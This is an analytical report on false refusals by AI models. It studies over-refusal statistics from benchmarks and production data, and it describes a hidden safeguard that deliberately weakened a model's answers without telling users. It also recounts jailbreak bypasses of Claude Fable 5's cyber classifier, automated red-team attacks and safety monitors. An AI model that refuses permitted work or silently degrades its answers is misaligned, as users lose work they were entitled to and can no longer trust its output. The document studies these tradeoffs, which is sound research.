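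OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage sorts by topic. On Astra, fast classifiers pick out conversations related to biology or cybersecurity, and a "safety reasoner" then decides whether an answer falls into a category that OpenAI blocks. For some higher-risk uses, a probe-like classifier can also pause the answer while a second check decides whether it is harmful. The reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a written policy directly. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of reasoning can take a lot of time and computing, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The time and computing required are a good reason to reserve the reasoner for the second stage.

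### What a budget does when attacks increase

A provider with a fixed budget for blocking legitimate requests responds to attackers very differently from one that follows the cost-minimizing rule. In the earlier example, answering a malicious request does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Suppose two providers in that situation start with the same threshold, which blocks 1.2% of legitimate requests. One keeps that percentage as its budget, and the other follows the rule. The figures are per million requests.

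| Situation | False refusals, fixed budget | Missed attacks, fixed budget | False refusals, rule | Missed attacks, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious requests, d = 3 | 11,700 | 2.3 | 11,700 | 2.3 |
| 100 malicious requests, d = 3 | 11,700 | 23 | 66,800 | 6.7 |
| 100 malicious requests, d = 2 | 11,700 | 61 | 158,600 | 16 |

With the budget, legitimate users are no worse off when attackers become more numerous or better disguised. The victims of misuse bear all the added harm, and the total is larger, at about 244,000L in the second row compared with 134,000L under the rule. A fixed budget also doesn't shrink when attacks become rarer, so the provider may go on refusing people for little benefit.

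Choosing a budget still involves a judgment about how bad misuse is, even if nobody states it. When d is 3, the threshold that blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests is at a score 118 times as common among malicious requests as among legitimate ones. By the earlier rule, this threshold is best only if K is 118. If 1 request in a million is malicious, a provider that chooses this threshold is acting as if answering a malicious request did about 8,500 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. If 1 in 100,000 is malicious, the ratio is about 850.

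In practice, a provider can raise its false-refusal budget after an attack, and it then wrongly refuses legitimate users more often. Even if the budget stays the same, it limits only the total number of false refusals, so they can shift from one group of users to another. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their probe to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the same share as their other classifiers, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than those classifiers did. Similarly, a provider that retrains its classifier to catch a new kind of computer attack could stay within budget while wrongly refusing more programmers and fewer people in other fields.

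### The safety margin and the four request categories

Anthropic describes its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 by type of activity. The table gives another example of each of the four categories introduced earlier.

| Category | Example | What Anthropic means to block |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging a water system by computer | Everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in | Everything, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
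| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | A large fraction, as a safety margin, though many requests should pass |
| Benign | Analyzing logs after an intrusion | Nothing, though the margin catches some of these requests too |

The prohibited category contains work that helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, including ways of evading security software, but it blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks.

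The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Searching code for flaws, for instance, counts as high-risk rather than low-risk if other widely available models can't easily find those flaws. Identically worded requests about different code could therefore fall into different categories. As other companies' models improve, the same request can also move from high-risk to low-risk.

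The safety margin catches more harmful requests and also limits the damage when someone gets around the classifier. According to Anthropic, a bypass often gets an attacker only slightly past the boundary. If the nearest blocked requests are low-risk, the attacker gains little from a small bypass.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that d is 3 and the threshold is 1.5, so that both error rates are 6.7%. The provider fears a disguise that would lower the scores of malicious requests by 0.5. If it lowers the threshold to 1.0 in advance, it will still miss only 6.7% of malicious requests when the disguise appears. But it will block 16% of legitimate requests instead of 6.7%, even if no one ever uses the disguise.

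A provider that uses a budget limits false refusals and accepts the harmful requests it then misses, whereas one that uses a margin accepts more false refusals to be confident that few harmful requests get through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, then tightened the classifier further because of a reported attack in June 2026. It knew the larger margin would frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. Without that margin, some users might have had to wait for a later release, rather than getting the same model with fewer refusals.

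### How OpenAI and Google describe their tuning

OpenAI likewise starts strict and plans to loosen its safeguards later. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was legitimate. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system on difficult examples of high-risk activity, and the system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The system card lists no false-positive rate beside these figures, so readers can't tell from them how much legitimate work the monitor also blocks.

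Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the model's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately intended. They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Attackers are not responsible for all of this friction, because Astra also has a monitor for signs that the model itself is acting without authorization, and OpenAI would have a reason to run it even if every user were honest.

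OpenAI's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts fits the cost-minimizing rule in one respect. If an account's history makes misuse more likely, its base rate p is higher and its best threshold is lower. The provider can respond to suspicious behavior without refusing more requests from everyone else. But a security researcher whose work resembles an attack may still get the stricter settings, and OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". Businesses that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

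Better training can reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Biology was an exception. In a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

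Google DeepMind ties its strongest safeguards to what a model can do. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for identifying the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards, testing whether models have reached them, and preparing mitigations in advance. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the areas covered, including cybersecurity, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. Safeguards can therefore become stricter as models become more capable, even if the number of attackers stays the same, much as a larger H lowers the best threshold in the rule.

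For ordinary safety tuning, Google compares each model with the one before it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model improved on Gemini 3.0 Pro in safety and tone overall "while keeping unjustified refusals low". Scores on the individual safety and tone tests changed by no more than 0.33 percentage points in either direction. Because these scores are differences between two models, they show whether tuning made a model stricter, but not how often it refuses legitimate requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a later model, notes under known limitations that the company is still working on resistance to jailbreaks and has recently strengthened its safeguards against severe risks.

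## How one reported attack tightened Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The threshold rule implies that a provider should usually block more legitimate requests once it believes attackers can get past its filter. Anthropic did this openly in June 2026, when it responded to the Amazon report with a stricter classifier for Fable 5. A government order came after the report and before the new classifier, and the rule does not account for that order.

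### From launch to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, offered only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic reported at the time that Fable's deliberately cautious safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on false refusals. The average also covers all users, and people who work on security probably triggered the safeguards far more often than most. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

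Amazon's researchers found prompts that got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Friday, June 12, that both models would come under export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The order barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The company then suspended access for everyone, three days after the launch.

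Accounts of the government's reasons differ. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amodei argued in calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) reported that the White House was worried about China gaining access.

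Anthropic trained the new classifier while both models were offline. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 in a letter. In it, he credited Anthropic with taking steps "in close coordination with the US government", according to Asokan's *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

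The suspension hurt legitimate users much more than the cautious tuning had, because it left everyone with Opus 4.8 or some other model for 19 days. At launch, at most 5% of sessions involved a fallback. At that rate, and assuming steady use, the safeguards would have taken at least 380 days to affect as many sessions.

### Little gain for attackers, more blocks for users

Anthropic also checked whether the reported results had required Fable 5. It found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had only given access to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the models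 it named were already available, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

An attacker who can get the same answer elsewhere gains little from a bypass. The harm H in the threshold rule should therefore count only uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other available tools give. Suppose nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway because attackers could use another model. In the earlier example with d = 3 and 1 malicious request in 10,000, the best false-positive rate would then fall from 6.7% to 1.2%. If other models help attackers just as much, the rule gives no reason to block.

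Even an attacker who stays with Fable may lose little from the new classifier, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, like other models, could identify the same flaws, although it has some safeguards of its own.

Legitimate users were worse off, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that prompted the change had given attackers almost nothing. Anthropic responded more to the perceived risk and the government's order than to how much the bypass helped attackers. Before the order, Anthropic risked giving a few answers it would rather not have given if it left the technique open, but afterward it risked losing its most capable public model.

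Users were better off with the stricter Fable 5 than with none, but worse off than if the government had not acted and Anthropic had not changed the classifier.

### The case for the stricter classifier

Weaker models could match Amazon's examples, but the same technique might also have worked on flaws that only a model as strong as Fable 5 can find or exploit. The underlying model is very capable without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes a test on known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defenses removed, in which Mythos 5 built working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. If a bypass gave attackers that ability, the harm could be far greater than anything in Amazon's report.

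Anthropic had other reasons for caution. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole range of harmful behavior, in a brief first round of testing, though outside testers had found none in over 1,000 hours of searching before launch. Anthropic also expected determined attackers, since criminals can make money from cyberattacks, and closing a known gap quickly leaves them less to build on.

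Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This secondhand account is some reassurance about the new classifier, but it doesn't establish that the extra refusals were necessary, since CAISI thought well of the old safeguards too.

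Part of the disagreement in June was about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no common way to decide. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. The scale wouldn't settle whether the technique could be extended to harder targets, but it would give companies and officials a reason to look for evidence on that question before restricting everyone.

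### How many more requests did it block?

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the new classifier raised false refusals. The company's announcement gave no false-positive rate from before or after the change, and nobody appears to have published both rates since. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive cybersecurity, but didn't estimate the increase in false refusals.

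Outsiders would have trouble measuring the extra false alarms now. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a pre-suspension test of how often the safeguards blocked harmless multiple-choice academic questions, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It cautions that the rates are a snapshot, because Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model. Academic questions also reveal little about programming, where Anthropic expected the extra false alarms. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that testing the model with its classifiers bypassed would not help either, because the public can't use that version.

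After Fable 5 returned in July, many users complained that it had become less capable. The blogger paddo recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that an outside benchmarking group soon found that the model itself had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This secondhand account is consistent with Anthropic's warning, but it doesn't provide the missing rate.

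It is also unclear how much of the tightening was due to the attack and how much to the government's order. Anthropic judged the bypass minor but says it moved quickly to fix it, so it might have trained a stricter classifier even if the government had done nothing. A single case that involved a cabinet secretary is weak evidence of how providers respond to bypasses that researchers report privately.

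### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Another argument about Fable 5's safeguards had begun within hours of the launch. Anthropic was also limiting the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Unlike the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, this one deliberately made the model's answers less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, where it estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

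Anthropic gave its reasons in a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the provider has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests. Anthropic had therefore expected to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

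Legitimate users face a tradeoff between visible and hidden safeguards. Each visible block helps an attacker locate the boundary, so the provider may need a wider safety margin. Hiding the safeguard can therefore reduce false positives, but it makes each one worse. Without a notice, a user doesn't know to rephrase the request or switch models, and may take a weakened answer for the model's best work and build on it.

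Researchers protested. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's. His objection would also apply to a visible block. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

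The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic then revised the system card to clarify that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the others.

The Anthropic spokesperson's warning to Fortune about more false positives came with this reversal. If the company's reasoning was right, users would have to accept more false refusals in order to know when a refusal had occurred, partly because some people probe safeguards to defeat them. It is harder to say which of these refusals were false. Anthropic argued that the limits avoided helping those most willing to violate its terms, but critics thought that much of the restricted work was legitimate science.

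### Looser safeguards in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to the system card, the company expected the new model's cybersecurity safeguards to produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, before the June tightening. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. If false positives did fall below their launch level, Anthropic had more than reversed June's increase within two months of Fable 5's return.

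Some of this drop came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had restricted. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. When a provider allows something it used to block deliberately, interventions drop even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

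Other evidence suggests that the classifier did become more accurate. Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. The old policy did not call for blocking most of this work, which included writing secure code and repairing known flaws. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts and learn from each block.

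The new policy makes the June tightening look more doubtful. Amazon's researchers had mostly gotten Fable 5 to identify flaws. When the security firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, its automated attacker got the model to identify known flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to write a working exploit. Anthropic noted that its current policy permits what the attacker obtained. Some of Amazon's requests might still fail today, since the policy still blocks exploit development. Anthropic may also have loosened the policy because competing models had improved by September, in which case the June block could have been reasonable at the time.

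Anthropic also seems to have responded differently to a later weakness. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit from it alone, but in four sessions they obtained one by combining its help with that of a less capable model. Each request to Fable was of a kind the policy allows, so blocking these requests would have meant refusing many legitimate users too. Anthropic expected that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. It had similar evidence in June and tightened the classifier anyway, but this time no export order was in force.

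The remaining blocks still make the model less useful. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. paddo attributes the difference to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says only that the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores. If they explain the whole difference, they must have intervened in at least 5% of attempts, because each intervention can turn at most one success into a failure. Everyday requests may trigger the safeguards less often than these difficult benchmark tasks.

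False refusals also hurt Anthropic when they drive customers away. Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A provider that loses business this way has a reason to reduce false refusals even if nobody compensates the users.

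Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust, as Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two successive 60% reductions would leave cybersecurity blocks at roughly 16% of their level under Fable 5, although the first figure covers only Claude Code and the second covers several products. Over the same months, the underlying model became better at finding and exploiting flaws, which should make the threshold stricter, all else equal. Better classifiers and a narrower policy appear to have outweighed that effect.

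Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit development and authorized break-in testing, so the shop programmer who wanted a test exploit would still get an answer from Opus 4.8, the same fallback model as in June. As Fable improves while the fallback stays the same, users lose more from each remaining false refusal in cybersecurity.

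## How often legitimate requests are refused

A 60% fall in blocks doesn't show how many legitimate requests are still refused. Researchers outside the AI companies usually estimate this with benchmarks of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Refusal rates on these benchmarks range from 0% to over 90%, whereas Anthropic found in one production test that its classifiers flagged only about 0.05% of queries. Both kinds of figure can be right, because the benchmarks count refusals among prompts chosen to look dangerous, while the production test counted flags among queries in actual use.

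### From XSTest to FalseReject

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first benchmark devoted to false refusals. It has 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game. It also has 200 unsafe questions, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. These were made by changing a few words in the safe questions, for example turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person".

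Meta's Llama 2 did worst of the models tested, fully refusing 38% of the safe questions and partly refusing another 21.6%. When asked about killing time at an airport, for instance, it declined to promote illegal activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Much of the problem came from the system prompt that Meta supplied with the model. Full refusals fell to 14% without the prompt, and Meta dropped it after this and other criticism. GPT-4 fully refused 16 questions (6.4%), 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters.

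Hand-written questions soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing and produced 80,000 prompts. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests, then reworded each one into five meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether the reworded prompts were safe. The benchmark also includes a hard subset of about 1,300 prompts that several leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of this subset and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3%.

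Choosing prompts that several models refused makes labeling errors more important. After comparing the three-model vote with expert judgments, Cui and colleagues estimated that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed might be harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be as many as 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones, so the mislabeled prompts will tend to be concentrated in the hard subset, and some of the refusals there may be correct.

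Zhang and colleagues built FalseReject by having one model write a prompt, a second judge whether it is unsafe, and the first revise it to look more dangerous while staying harmless. Human annotators then checked the test set of about 1,100 prompts and kept those that seem sensitive but that a model could safely answer given enough context. FalseReject's standard for a false refusal is therefore looser than that of XSTest, whose questions were meant to be clearly safe as written.

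The refusal rate also depends on whether researchers count partial answers as refusals. Zhang and colleagues separated direct refusals from partial answers, which avoid anything harmful but still give some help. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5% of the prompts and directly refused 0.3%, so its refusal rate is 12.5% if partial answers count as refusals and 0.3% if they don't. For Llama 3.1 405B, the corresponding rates are 44% and 25%. For a user, a partial answer is effectively a refusal only if it leaves out something they needed.

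### The 0.89 correlation between safety and false refusal

Cui and colleagues compared how often 32 models refused the hard subset with how often they refused 600 harmful prompts. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings of the models are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Models that refused more harmful prompts therefore usually refused more harmless ones too.

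This is what one would expect if models differed mainly in their threshold for refusing. But the choice of prompts may have strengthened the correlation. The same rewriting process produced both the harmless and the harmful set, and the harmful set consisted of prompts that the three judges had found unsafe. A model that refused prompts because they contained alarming words would refuse many in both sets, even if it were not good at recognizing danger. The 32 models are also not independent comparisons, because they came from only eight families, and models in the same family often share data and training methods.

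Changing one thing about a single model gives better evidence of cause. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be safe as well as helpful, all four refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were around 20% and 10%. Most of the jailbreak defenses they tried on two models also increased both kinds of refusal. Stricter safeguards can therefore cause false refusals, but how many they cause for each additional harmful prompt refused varies a lot between models.

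The GPT-4 models refused many more harmful prompts than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but a similar or smaller share of harmless ones, which means the separation d had increased. A high correlation across models therefore doesn't imply that every gain in safety requires refusing more legitimate requests. It also doesn't explain why a provider chose a strict setting.

### Six models in August 2026

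For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of persuasion, Jordan (2026) looked for refused prompts by sending 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks once to each of six models. The benchmarks treated 5,914 of these prompts as benign, 601 as harmful and the rest as controversial. A written reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one.

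The table shows refusals written by the models themselves. The last row adds the prompts that Anthropic's classifier stopped before Opus 5 could finish an answer.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
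| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| Opus 5, blocked by classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |

XSTest is now nearly saturated. The rates in its column represent one to seven refused questions each, too few to rank the models reliably. Its questions have been public since 2023, so some of the progress since Llama 2 may come from training on them. Every model still refuses between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject.

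Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate of the six models on the OR-Bench subset, at 6.2%, when only the models' own responses are counted. Including the classifier's blocks raises its rate to 23.6%, which is the fourth-lowest even after allowing for the much smaller number of blocks by other providers. The classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on that subset.

Across the collection, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and Opus 5 itself refused another 790, so about half of the refusals didn't depend on the model's judgment. Some of these prompts should be refused. Among the benign prompts, the classifier stopped 517, and Jordan's rates imply that the model refused about 320 more. That makes about 837 false refusals, or 14% of the benign prompts, and the classifier caused about 62% of them.

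Ordinary users would see much lower rates than these, and the mix of prompts also affects any estimate of how often a block is wrong. About 65% of the prompts the classifier blocked were benign, but so were 77% of all the prompts. In real traffic, malicious requests are probably much rarer, while most legitimate requests look nothing like the benign prompts tested here.

Researchers can also miscount refusals by searching for stock phrases. Across the whole collection, that method would have given GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. It would have given Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to refuse in a conversational tone. Cui and colleagues used phrase matching for their full set of 80,000 prompts and found that it agreed closely with GPT-4's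 judgments on two models they checked, but newer models evidently word their refusals differently.

### RefusalBench: 141 requests about protein design

A collection of test prompts that covers many topics may greatly understate how often a model refuses people in one specialized field. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests for help with computational protein design. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and only the target protein changes within each set. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*.

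Weidener and colleagues call these three tiers benign, borderline and dual-use. They sent every prompt to every model five times and had three judge models classify the responses. They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or deflected to a different task, but not if it gave partial help.

Refusal rates on the benign tier ranged from 0% for four models to 91.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Thirteen models refused at most 6% of requests and the other six refused at least 32%, so none was close to the 20% average. A protein designer's experience therefore depends heavily on which company's model they use.

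#### Measuring whether a model refuses the right requests

A high refusal rate doesn't make a model good at telling safe requests from dangerous ones. To measure that ability, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = detection rate − false-positive rate

J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts, treated as the detection rate, minus the refusal rate on benign prompts, treated as the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones, so its J is only 0.04. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, though six models refused more prompts overall.

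Treating dual-use prompts as the dangerous group is debatable. Weidener and colleagues used public databases to assign the tiers. A human protein without a biosecurity flag is labeled benign. A target is labeled dual-use if it is a toxin, or if it comes from an organism that the US government regulates as a select agent or that requires the highest level of laboratory containment. These labels describe the target, not the user's purpose, and the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context. For example, designing a protein that binds to a toxin might be a step toward an antidote. Refusing that request could be a false refusal, but it counts as a success in J.

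Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly ask for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows J calculated both ways for seven of the models.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Plainly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
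| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second among the 19 models when the plainly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones. If most people who send dual-use prompts are legitimate researchers, the ranking that uses the plainly harmful prompts is better evidence of how well a model serves them. But Gemini gave only partial help with 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and nobody has checked how useful or dangerous those answers were.

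J also weights both error rates equally and does not depend on how common malicious requests are. Blocking requests at a given score raises J whenever that score is more common among malicious requests than among legitimate ones, so J is highest when K, the smallest likelihood ratio at which the provider blocks, equals 1. Under the cost-minimizing rule, K equals 1 only in special cases. When d is 3, a threshold of 1.5 gives the highest J, about 0.87. In the earlier example with 1 malicious request in 1,000, the best threshold refuses 23% of legitimate requests and misses 1.2% of malicious ones, which gives a J of 0.76. A provider can therefore lower its J by moving to a threshold that better reflects the harm at stake.

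#### The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically on these prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both refused all the dual-use prompts, so J, the difference between the two refusal rates, fell from 0.67 to 0.23. When each prompt was scored by the majority result of five trials, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

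Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration with no safety gain. That is correct for their prompts, because detection was already 100%. But Anthropic might have accepted more false refusals to catch harmful requests disguised as benign ones, and the benchmark couldn't have detected that benefit because it didn't include any.

The extra refusals may not come from the model. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models (99.8%) cited safety policy, and in a follow-up test most came back as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their results as measuring everything between the user and the answer, including any filter Anthropic adds. Changing the system prompt also had little effect on these models overall, but when it identified the user as a credentialed researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals on the 12 benign prompts in that test rose from 41.7% to 61.7%.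 Campbell and colleagues found a similar pattern when people defending computer systems said they were authorized.

#### How far these results apply

All five researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they address people who build automated protein-design systems. Such developers may prefer models that refuse less. But the team published its code, main prompts and the judges' verdicts, so readers can check the counts. It withheld the 15 harmful prompts for safety.

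The narrow subject, protein design, is a bigger limitation. Each model's benign refusal rate comes from only 47 different prompts, and repeating a prompt five times gives less information than asking five different ones. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of those to design an enzyme, so a protein design benchmark with more structure prediction would have given them a much lower rate.

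High refusal rates on such a test may also reflect a deliberate policy. Weeks after these tests, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that misuse could be catastrophic. If Weidener and colleagues had tested that model, it would presumably have refused close to 100% of benign requests. A low J would then have reflected how much Anthropic was willing to block, and would have been little evidence of how well its classifier could have separated the tiers under a narrower policy.

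### Why production rates are much lower

Everyday traffic contains few requests like the ones in these benchmarks. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals, so they built difficult ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 resembles the OR-Bench hard subset, and a provider refuses 23.6% of those and no other legitimate requests. Its false-positive rate over all traffic would be 0.024%. Estimating the overall rate from a benchmark rate requires knowing how common such requests are, which none of these benchmarks measures.

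Production figures may also leave out some refusals. Anthropic's 0.05% figure counts only refusals by its classifiers, so it excludes requests the model itself declined. In Jordan's collection, counting only classifier refusals would have missed about 320 of Opus 5's 837 false refusals.

#### Requests, sessions and users

Even two production rates may not be comparable, because some providers count requests and others count sessions. Anthropic runs its automated safety checks on every user request to Fable 5 and 5.1, so a long session gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If each legitimate request has a chance q of triggering a block, and blocks are independent, the chance of at least one block in n requests is

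1 − (1 − q)^n

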